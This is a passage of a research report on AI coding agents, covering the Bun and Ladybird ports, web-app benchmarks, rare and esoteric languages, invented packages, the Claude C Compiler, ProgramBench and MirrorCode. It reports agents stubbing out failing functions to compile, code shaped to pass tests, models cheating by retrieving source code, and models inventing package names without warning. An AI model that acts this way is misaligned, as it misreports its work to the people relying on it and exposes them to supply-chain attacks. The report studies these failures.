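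The port came to about 25,000 lines of Rust and took two weeks. Kling would have expected it to take several months by hand. He required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. He ran 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests, and found nothing that the port had broken. Willison (2026) thought that a test suite of this quality and a trusted original to compare against made the project much less risky.

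A much larger port followed in May. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents moved it from the language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the process on three files. Then up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to find out why it was wrong. None of the code worked at first. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then failures in basic commands, and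 finally the failing tests.

After 11 days the new version passed the whole test suite of over a million checks on every supported platform. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

Sumner watched the agents work for most of the 11 days and read much of the code himself. When he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to make them reject such workarounds.

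By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, which is a very low rate. The team had fixed all 19, but the test suite and the reviewers had missed every one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One example involves assertions, which stop a program if some condition is false. In Bun's Zig code, whatever is inside an assertion always runs. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the version shipped to users. One of these contained a step that the development server needed to update pages after a code change, so the step worked in the developers' own builds but was missing from users' builds. In another case, an agent had put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about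 270,000, fewer than some real projects had.

The porting evidence therefore comes closer to showing constant success than the translation evidence does, but only for behaviour that the tests cover. The 19 regressions are only the known ones, and in July ordinary users could try the Rust version only as a preview of the next release. However, Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, so users may well end up with fewer bugs overall.

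Two successful ports aren't enough to estimate a success rate, especially since people are more likely to write about a port that worked than about one they gave up on. Both engineers also knew their programs very well and had excellent test suites, which many programs lack.

### Web applications under fixed rules

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested whether agents can build a new web application from an empty folder, with no original to compare it with. They also tested how much worse agents do when they have to follow rules about how to build it.

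The researchers used one application throughout, a small publishing site with articles, comments, users, profiles and tags. It is a CRUD application with 19 standard operations. A formal specification defines each operation, including the exact form of every request and reply. The design is public and well known. The researchers chose it partly because the models had probably seen it in training, so the study is a good test of familiar work.

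Every task named a web framework, a library that supplies the skeleton of a web application. There were four for Python (Flask, FastAPI, Django and aiohttp) and four for JavaScript (Express, Fastify, Hono and Koa). The researchers then added up to three kinds of rule:

- The code had to follow Clean Architecture, with four layers in separate directories and dependencies running in only one direction.
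- The application had to store its data in a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- It had to reach the database through a particular object-relational mapper, a library that lets programmers work with database records as ordinary objects.

The different combinations made 80 tasks, and each agent tried each of its tasks three times. The researchers then sent 32 requests to the finished application and made 291 checks on the replies. Separate programs checked whether the code obeyed the rules, and any run that broke a rule scored zero.

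Seven models took part, working through one or both of two agent programs, the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent and the fuller OpenHands. The researchers tried the more expensive models on only 16 of the tasks. They then looked at the eight combinations of model and agent that passed more than half of the checks when they had only a framework to follow. With all three kinds of rule in force, these combinations lost 30 percentage points on average, falling from about 78% of checks to about 49%. Five of them did as follows:

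| Model and agent | Checks passed: framework only | Checks passed: all rules | Runs fully correct: framework only | Runs fully correct: all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 78.6% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 46.1% | 45.8% | 6.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 53.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 48.0% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
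| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 52.2% | 62.5% | 33.3% |

The share of checks passed and the share of runs in which every part of the application works can rank models in opposite orders. When given only a framework to follow, MiniMax-M2.5 passed far more checks than GPT-5-mini but produced a fully correct application less often. GPT-5-mini's failed checks were concentrated in fewer runs. The comparison is rough because MiniMax-M2.5 attempted only the smaller set of tasks.

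Under all the rules, MiniMax-M2.5 passed 78.6% of the checks but got everything right in only one run out of twelve. Dente and colleagues prefer the share of checks passed because a single wrong reply fails a whole run, which makes the share of fully correct runs noisy. But that stricter figure matters more to an engineer who wants to put the application into service, because even if a failed check takes only five minutes to fix, somebody first has to find the fault.

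The rules lowered scores partly because some of them add work. An application that must use a database can't just keep its records in memory, and it has more places where something can go wrong. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points on average, and requiring SQLite lowered them by 14. But requiring Clean Architecture, which only changes how the code is organised, still lowered them by 9. The mapper made little difference once a database was required. Very few of the losses came from runs that worked but broke a rule, and without the penalty for breaking rules, the average drop would have been 28 points instead of 30.

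About 71% of the failures examined in detail for two models were logic errors, in which the server started but gave wrong answers. Faulty database queries and misuse of the mapper were the most common causes overall. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors occurred because Fastify by default rejects a certain kind of request with an empty body. The model's own code was correct, but it had not allowed for this default.

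The differences between frameworks don't fit a simple version of the frequency claim. Averaged over three models and all levels of rules, agents passed about 50% of checks with Express, Koa and Flask, but only 25% with Django and 24% with FastAPI. Django and FastAPI are among the most popular Python frameworks, so rarity can't be the main reason for their low scores. Dente and colleagues point out that both do a lot implicitly. For example, Django finds parts of an application through naming conventions, while Flask programmers have to specify most connections themselves. Rarity may explain the lowest score, 18.5% for Hono, which needs an extra adapter in their test setting.

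Agents also failed many tasks when they started from an existing application. The researchers took existing versions of the same application, removed some features and asked agents to put them back. GPT-5.2 did best, with 55% of the tasks fully correct.

These models are now well behind the leading ones, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. The study also had only 12 runs per level for its strongest models, and the results were uneven, with GPT-5.2 doing better with three kinds of rule than with two. Still, the study shows that in early 2026, even models that passed most of the checks did not consistently succeed at building a familiar application from familiar parts.

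### Working code and secure code

A web application can pass all its tests and still be insecure, because ordinary tests rarely check whether an attacker could break in. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. Checkmarx, a security company that sells tools for finding flaws in software, funded the study. It benefits from findings that AI-written code is insecure, but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

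Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 coding tasks from two existing benchmarks. In one benchmark, the model writes short pieces of code. In the other, it works inside real open-source projects that once had a known vulnerability. Each task makes it easy to introduce one particular flaw.

The models produced working code in 83% to 95% of tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But usual success fell to 24% to 36% when the code also had to avoid the flaw each task was designed to invite. An engineer who tests only whether the code works would call these models reliable. Flawed code is probably less common in everyday work, since the tasks are built around known traps. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and a real application may have many places where one could occur.

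Unstated requirements don't seem to fully explain the failures. Telling the models to follow good security practice improved the results on the open-source projects by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Having the models list possible threats before writing code raised the share of secure, working answers to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%, but these extra steps made the work four to five times as expensive. Asking for more reasoning did not make the code safer, and it halved the number of working solutions.

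The models repeated security flaws that had been public knowledge before their training, even though they could often name the right defence when asked. In several cases a model described the defence in its plan and then wrote code without it. One possible reason, based on the frequency claim, is that much published code leaves such defences out, so the insecure version may be more common. The study did not test this. If it is right, familiarity with a task can harm a model's work as well as help it, because the model learns common mistakes along with the common approach.

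## What happens when the programming language or library is rare?

The cleanest way to test the effect of familiarity is to change only the programming language. Researchers can take a problem that models solve easily in Python, ask for the same program in a rare language, and run the same tests on it. Because the requirements and tests stay the same, unstated requirements and missing checks can't explain a drop in the score. The main weakness of this method is that a rare language may also be difficult, and some of the languages in these experiments would slow down any programmer.

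### A new language with a manual

Cangjie is a language for ordinary programming that Huawei first released in June 2024, so models have had little public code to learn from. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, adapted 155 problems to it from HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python exercises. They gave three models different amounts of help. With none, a model wrote the program from memory. With search, it could query the official documentation for up to five rounds and then had to give its answer. As an agent, it had up to 15 turns in which to search the documentation, run code and try its solution on public tests. Hidden tests decided the score:

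| Model | From memory | With search | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

Most failures came from difficulty with the language rather than with the problems. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from memory, only half of its programs compiled, but about nine in ten of those that did were correct.

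The agent needed both the documentation and the compiler. Removing either the ability to run code or the main search tool lowered Qwen3-Max's score to 53.5%, hardly better than with plain search.

Including some Cangjie code in the prompt also helped. In another test, the models had to repair 32 Cangjie programs, each with one bug. Without reference material, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max repaired more than half of them, although they could write almost no working Cangjie from scratch. Repairs need less new code, but the faulty program also gives the model an example of the language.

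### One task, turn by turn

Shen and colleagues recorded how Qwen3-Max solved one of these problems, a function that decides whether a string is a valid date.

In its first two turns, the agent searched the documentation for how to split a string and how to convert a string to an integer. It then tried to open a page at a path that didn't exist, so it listed the documentation's contents and found the page on conversions.

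The agent's first code, in turn 6, tested only the conversion from a string to an integer. In turn 7 the agent ran the whole function, and the output showed that the function mishandled Cangjie's Option type. An Option holds either a value or nothing, and a program has to handle both cases. The agent looked up the type and revised the function. In turn 10 the compiler returned an "undeclared identifier" error because the code used part of a library without importing it. The agent looked up the library's path, added the import and submitted a correct function in turn 12.

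Neither error had anything to do with dates. A good Python programmer in their first week of Cangjie could easily have made both.

### Feedback without a manual

Companies use the programming language ABAP to adapt SAP's business software. A great deal of ABAP code exists, but most of it is private, so little of it appears in training data. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in August and September 2025 on the 164 HumanEval problems and 16 tasks with database tables. Each task was run ten times. The models had no manual to search. After a failed attempt, a model received the error from the compiler or the tests and could correct its program, up to five times.

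GPT-5 solved 19.3% of tasks on the first attempt and 77.1% after the corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 24.1% to around 75%. Weaker models gained much less from the same corrections. Llama 3.3 70B rose from zero to 20.8%, and the Qwen coding models hardly improved.

The results suggest that the error messages caused most of GPT-5's improvement over six attempts, although the study had no comparison group that tried again without seeing them. If GPT-5 had learned nothing from its errors and every attempt had a 19% chance of success, it would have solved a typical task within six attempts in about 72% of its runs (1 − 0.81⁶ ≈ 0.72). Instead, it solved nearly every task either more than 90% of the time or less than 10% of the time. The final scores may still be slightly too high, because the tests that supplied the feedback also decided the result.

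The tasks that GPT-5 almost never solved are a different kind of problem. Wallraven and colleagues think that feedback mainly removes syntax errors, and that more rounds of it help little when the model has not understood the task.

### Esoteric languages

Programmers invent esoteric languages as jokes or puzzles, and hardly anyone uses them for real work. Brainfuck has eight commands and no variables or functions. It works on a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255, so even reading a two-digit number takes some effort. Befunge-98 code sits on a grid, and execution can move across it in any direction. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program looks like a play.

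Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the same 80 problems in each language. The problems are introductory exercises, such as sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor, and models solve nearly all of them in Python. The prompt included a short reference card for the language. The agents could run code as often as they liked and had three submissions per problem, each of which had to pass six hidden tests. These are the shares of problems solved:

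| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% |

GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, missed only one of the 320 problems, so this benchmark can measure little further improvement in the leading models. The wide spread of scores below it is more informative, because the same six agents scored within seven points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from popular Python projects. Models can therefore differ greatly on unfamiliar work even when their scores on familiar work are close.

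Among languages this rare, however, the awkwardness of the language seems to matter more than how much of it a model has seen. In a public collection of code, Sharma and colleagues counted roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, one Befunge-98 or Whitespace file for every million, and one Shakespeare file for every ten million. Brainfuck is the most common of the four, yet it was the hardest or joint hardest for five of the six agents.

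The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. One problem was to add two integers, which could be negative or too large for a single cell. Claude Opus 4.6's first submission, a 1,884-byte program, failed. The agent then wrote a Python library that tracks what each cell holds, stores a number as separate decimal digits with a sign, and outputs the Brainfuck code for each operation. It used the library to generate a 24,500-byte program that passed all six tests, and kept using the library for later problems.

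When the researchers banned metaprogramming, which is writing a program that writes another program, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The ban also took away the agents' command line, which may account for part of the drop. Programs that generated Brainfuck worked nearly as well in JavaScript and Rust as in Python.

This fits the frequency claim, because the agents did far better when they could write in a common language. But it also shows that an agent can get around the limit by doing the difficult work in a language it knows and using a generator to produce the code in the rare one.

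Explaining the strategy to weaker agents was not enough for them to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of the strategy. It solved 64 when the researchers gave it a library of helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. Haiku also remained among the lowest scorers however many times it could run its code.

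### Whole systems in MoonBit

All of these exercises are short. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 22 complete systems in MoonBit, a new general-purpose language with little public code. They estimate that an experienced developer would need weeks or months to build one. The systems included readers for common file formats, front ends for programming languages, and a solver for logic problems. Each task came with the official specification, a fixed set of functions to implement and a tenth of the tests. To succeed, an agent had to pass all the tests, including the hidden ones.

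GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 10. GPT-5.3-Codex took 2.3 hours to write its Python front end in about 8,000 lines of MoonBit. Less capable models had trouble even with the six easiest tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of those six, although it passed an average of 76% of the tests per task.

GPT-5.3-Codex's three failures were all among the eight hardest systems. Some failures in the study were also narrow. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex's logic solver passed 4,305 of 4,312 tests. Zhang and colleagues didn't have the agents build the same systems in a common language, so their results can't separate failures due to MoonBit from failures due to the size of the systems. But the best agents did build large programs in MoonBit, even though it has little public code.

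### How much of the gap closes

On HumanEval, documentation and a compiler closed roughly 70% of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in Cangjie and typical scores in Python. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the problems in Cangjie from memory and 82% with this help, while Sharma and colleagues report that models of its generation typically solve 95% to 100% in Python. The help may have closed more of the gap than this estimate suggests, because HumanEval is an old public benchmark and contamination probably raises the Python scores. With GPT-5.4 and the esoteric languages, hardly any gap remained.

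The frequency claim is therefore much more accurate for code a model writes from memory than for code a strong agent writes with a manual and a compiler. An engineer whose company has its own programming language should provide both, and probably some working helper code. Working this way takes more turns. The agent in the date example used 12 on a function that a model would normally write in one go in Python. Weaker models also benefit much less, because they often can't use an error message to correct their code.

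What remains are mostly the errors that a compiler does not report.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers build most software from packages, which are libraries they download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript or crates.io for Rust. There are far too many packages for a model to learn them all. Its weights may hold as little information about an obscure package that exists as about a plausible one that doesn't.

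For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named packages or language features that don't exist, and others asked for impossible algorithms or contained contradictory demands. The researchers sent them to 17 open-weight models, along with 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 130 of 138.

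Overall, the models made something up in response to 54% of the impossible requests. Larger models did better, but much more so on some kinds of request than on others:

| Size of model | Impossible algorithms and conflicting requirements | Software that does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters or fewer | 84% | 88% |
| 80 billion parameters or more | 32% | 61% |

Although a model can work out that two requirements conflict, it can't work out whether anyone has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, invented installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip for this nonexistent package, and 16 of the 17 models made the same mistake. DeepSeek-V3.2 also treated the package as real in all 22 requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package.

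Models caught 86% of misspelled package names but made up code for 94% of fictional packages whose names had ordinary spelling. Two-thirds of all fabrications came without a warning to the user. The study did not include the leading closed models, which may do better.

When a model invents a package name, trying to install the package normally fails, which reveals the mistake. But attackers can register names that models tend to invent, so that the installation succeeds and the developer's computer runs the attacker's code. Checking a package's publisher and age before installing it would be safer.

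### A specialised field in a common language

The finite element method predicts how an object will bend, vibrate or heat up by dividing it into many small pieces and solving equations over them. Textbooks cover it thoroughly, but far fewer people write finite element code than web applications. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 finite element tasks in Python that November. Each task had a detailed specification, and each model had five attempts.

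Without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct function in 87.1% of attempts, the best result, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 82.4%. GPT-6 Astra was better at writing tests, which counted only if they accepted a correct program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Its tests did so 82.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for Fable 5.1's. A model that writes specialised code well can evidently be poor at judging whether such code is correct.

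Results also varied widely between tasks. Fourteen of the 15 models succeeded every time at dividing a circle into triangles by a standard method, but all the models together succeeded in only four of 75 attempts at the formulas for an unusual element, the Specht triangle. The element's rarity may be the reason, but its formulas are also complicated, and the study could not separate the two effects.

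The researchers then let six of the models run and revise their code. This doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate in the simpler of two agent programs, from 32.9% to 65.9%. It also raised Claude Opus 5's chance of succeeding three times in a row from 65.9% to 77.1%. But some models got worse at tasks they had solved before.

Running a program is less informative here than in Cangjie, because a wrong formula produces plausible numbers, whereas a missing import stops the program. The agents had to devise their own checks. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 cases in which an agent still submitted a wrong program. In 73% of these cases, the checks covered too few situations. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a program for vibrating structures only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on distorted shapes. In 28.5% of cases, the checks contained the same mistake as the code. Kimi K3, for example,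 misinterpreted a material property both in its code and when calculating the expected answers, so its tests passed.

These failures have more to do with the lack of a good verifier than with rarity. Having a separate agent test the code without seeing the source helped considerably. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Fable 5.1 tested it, the chance of three successes in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote the code alone in a single pass. Even so, six of the 85 programs that Fable approved were wrong.

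## Can models build a large program from scratch?

Agents that start from an empty folder have to decide for themselves how to divide a program into parts, whereas in a port the original authors have already decided this. An early mistake can cause trouble in everything the agents build on it. In February 2026 a team of Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. Two benchmarks that followed in May and June ask agents to rebuild existing programs without seeing the code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved more than half of the tasks in one and none in the other.

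### The Claude C Compiler

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write one and described the result on 5 February in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents had to write the compiler in Rust, without outside libraries, and make it compatible with GCC, the standard free C compiler. It also had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Carlini specified a few parts of the design, such as the type of intermediate representation, but not how to build them.

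Each agent worked in a loop, starting a new session whenever it finished a task. The new session had no memory of the last one, so the agents kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches. No agent managed the others. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, and removed the file after merging its changes with everyone else's. A few agents had standing jobs, such as combining duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or criticising its design.

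The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He thought the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. He collected good test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build open-source programs, and added tests for the kinds of mistakes he noticed the agents making. He kept the test output short so that it did not fill the agents' context window. He also added a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running all of them.

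At first, hundreds of separate tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. Work on the Linux kernel was harder to divide. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents got no further than one.

Carlini solved this by writing a new test that used GCC as a trusted reference. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the agents could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. The agents did nearly all the programming, but a person worked out how they could make progress again.

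Progress slowed towards the end, when new features and fixes often broke code that had worked. Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks on each change. He also tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but did not fully succeed. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

One of these limitations is that the agents' compiler relies on GCC for the code that starts Linux on a PC. An x86 processor begins in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it, but the agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes. The agents had also begun writing an assembler and a linker, which carry out the last steps in making a program, but both still had bugs. Even with every optimisation turned on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation turned off. Carlini rated the compiler's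 own Rust code as reasonable but nowhere near the work of an expert.

He had given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The next model produced one that compiled Linux.

### Lattner's reading of the code

Anthropic published the compiler's full history, so outsiders could check how the agents had built it. Lattner found that the first major change to the repository already contained a classic compiler's basic architecture. The details closely followed LLVM, the framework he created. As in LLVM, the intermediate representation has an instruction called GetElementPtr, which calculates where a piece of data is in memory, and a step called Mem2Reg moves variables from memory into registers.

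Lattner was impressed that the agents had kept the architecture consistent across so many subsystems. He compared the result to the kind of competent textbook implementation a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

His main criticism was that several design choices seemed meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and thought its public list of bugs confirmed this.

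The programs that Carlini lists as successes are weak evidence against this criticism. The agents had worked specifically on getting SQLite, Redis and the Linux kernel to compile, so these programs were in effect part of the test suite. A fairer test would be to compile programs that no agent had worked on. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark from Weco AI, builds a similar check into every task. Agents working on a database, for instance, can see tests of its individual commands, but hidden tests combine several commands in one query. The difference between an agent's scores on the visible and hidden tests measures how closely it has fitted its program to the visible ones.

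Compilers may also be an unusually favourable case, since much commercial software is less orderly. Lattner points out that compilers have clear layers, consistent names and an unambiguous measure of success, which makes them easy for people and models to learn from.

### Was the compiler copied?

Carlini called the compiler a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. The term normally describes a project written by people who have never seen the code they are imitating. Lattner thinks the model had clearly trained on both GCC and LLVM, and writes that it "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". Others found standard headers and utility code in the compiler that closely resembled existing versions.

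Lattner finds it ridiculous to criticise the compiler for learning from earlier ones, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang, LLVM's C compiler. But he thinks the law has not yet adapted to systems that learn from so much existing code and can reproduce parts of it.

Memory alone probably can't explain the result. Earlier Claude models had presumably trained on the same public compilers, but they could not write one that compiled a large program. The inefficient output also suggests that the agents did not reproduce the parts of GCC that make programs fast. But familiarity surely helped with the architecture, which most compilers share, and the model got it right almost immediately. Asking agents to build a compiler with an unusual structure would better test the claim that models can build new systems.

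### ProgramBench

Reimplementation means writing a new program that behaves like an existing one, without seeing the original source code. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) collected 200 open-source programs for agents to reimplement. The smallest has 212 lines of code and the median is 8,635. The largest include FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the programming language PHP.

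For each task, an agent gets the finished program, which it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. It has no internet access. It can use any programming language and code structure.

Hidden tests determine the score. To produce them, the researchers had another agent study each original program, including its source code, run it on many inputs and record what it did. The agent kept adding tests to reach code that earlier tests had missed. The researchers then discarded any test that the original program did not pass every time, or that a dummy program could pass. This left a median of 770 tests per program.

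Nine models attempted each program once, using a simple agent program with a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours. No model passed all the tests for any program. These are the results for five of the models on a looser standard:

| Model | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Model calls per program | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
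| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Largely the same programs were hard for all the models. The models did better on small command-line tools such as fzf, which searches lists, than on FFmpeg or PHP. Training data probably contains far more text about FFmpeg and PHP than about most of the small tools, so complexity seems to matter more here than familiarity.

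In 98.1% of runs, the agent decided it had finished before its time ran out. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in about 40% of its runs it never changed a file after writing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more persistent and kept switching between trying out the original program and revising its own.

Yang and colleagues also compared the structure of the models' code with that of the human originals, using the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The models' versions had a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The models also wrote fewer and longer functions. Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote about a quarter as many functions as the human programmers, and its functions were 46% longer on average.

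These versions could fail up to a quarter of the tests, so some of the missing code is probably for features they lack. The tests also didn't reward code that other people could maintain. The comparison therefore shows how models organise a program when nobody asks for a particular structure, but it is weaker evidence of how well they could organise one if asked.

To find out whether models were reciting code from memory, the researchers repeated the benchmark but required the agent to use a different programming language from the original. This should lower the score of a model that relied on the original code. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 got clearly worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the remaining models scored about the same as before.

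These results are hard to interpret. Agents had already chosen a different language in half of the original runs, so the rule affected only the other half. The two Opus models may have done worse because they had been drawing on memorised code, or because the original language suited the program better, as its developers presumably thought. The GPT models' improvement makes more sense if they had been choosing their languages badly. Yang and colleagues suggest that models don't reliably know which language they would do best in. Under the rule, the share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%.

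The researchers gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged three of the models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by finding the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain.

### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode* is a similar benchmark with 25 programs, developed by the research group Epoch AI and METR, which independently evaluates AI models. The programs range from simple Unix utilities to interpreters and tools for cryptography and biology. As in ProgramBench, an agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but can't see the source code or use the internet.

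One important difference is that MirrorCode's agents also receive a large set of example tests, which they can run as often as they like. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of each program's tests, so that an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers in a table. To solve a task, the agent's program must produce exactly the same text as the original on every test, visible or hidden. Epoch AI also told some agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

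The other big difference is the budget. Epoch AI notes that many benchmarks spend only $1 to $10 on a task, even when the task would take a person weeks. MirrorCode originally allowed a billion tokens per attempt, had a separate budget for the largest programs, and set no time limit. One attempt lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

At the June launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Most failed attempts passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

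The best-known example is gotree, a set of more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees, which show how species are related. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The test they failed covers an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Most users would probably never notice this failure, but under MirrorCode's rules it means no model has solved gotree.

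Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes further results showing that at least one attempt was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and that the best attempt passed over 99% of the tests for another four. These figures pool the attempts of all the models, so they are higher than any one model's success rate. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. The models also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

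Reports seem to conflict on how well the models did on the largest programs. Clark quotes the developers as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, but The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in the "large" category. Both could be true if the new version of pkl failed a few tests, as gotree did, or if pkl belongs to a smaller category. Line count is only a rough guide to difficulty. For example, one 87,000-line program in the benchmark selects and reorders the columns of a table.

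Newer models have overtaken those first tested on both benchmarks, so these scores probably understate what the best models of December 2026 can do. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a harder version of MirrorCode, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the original MirrorCode paper. This version leaves out the small programs, allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and usually requires agents to rebuild each program in both Go and Ada, a language with much less public code.

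### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Opus 4.7's success rate was 56% on MirrorCode and zero on ProgramBench, so the difference must come from the benchmarks. None of the published comparisons above varied the benchmarks' features one at a time, so what follows is inference from how the benchmarks work.

Both benchmarks require a perfect score, which is much harder to get if an agent can't see any of the tests. If a program has an independent 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it will pass all of them only 0.995⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 2% of the time. If the agent can see 66% of the tests and fixes every failure among them, the program can fail only the 262 hidden tests, and its chance of a perfect score rises to 0.995²⁶² ≈ 27%. In practice, failures cluster and one change often fixes several of them, so both figures are probably too low.

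The strict rule helps explain why ProgramBench's top score was zero, but not why the models did so badly on the looser standard of passing 95% of a program's tests. A program that passes 99.5% of its tests would meet that standard, yet Opus 4.7 met it for only six of the 200 programs.

Raising ProgramBench's limits without changing anything else would probably not have helped much, even though Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on the average ProgramBench program. The limits hardly ever forced an agent to stop, and Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.7 despite spending seven times as much.

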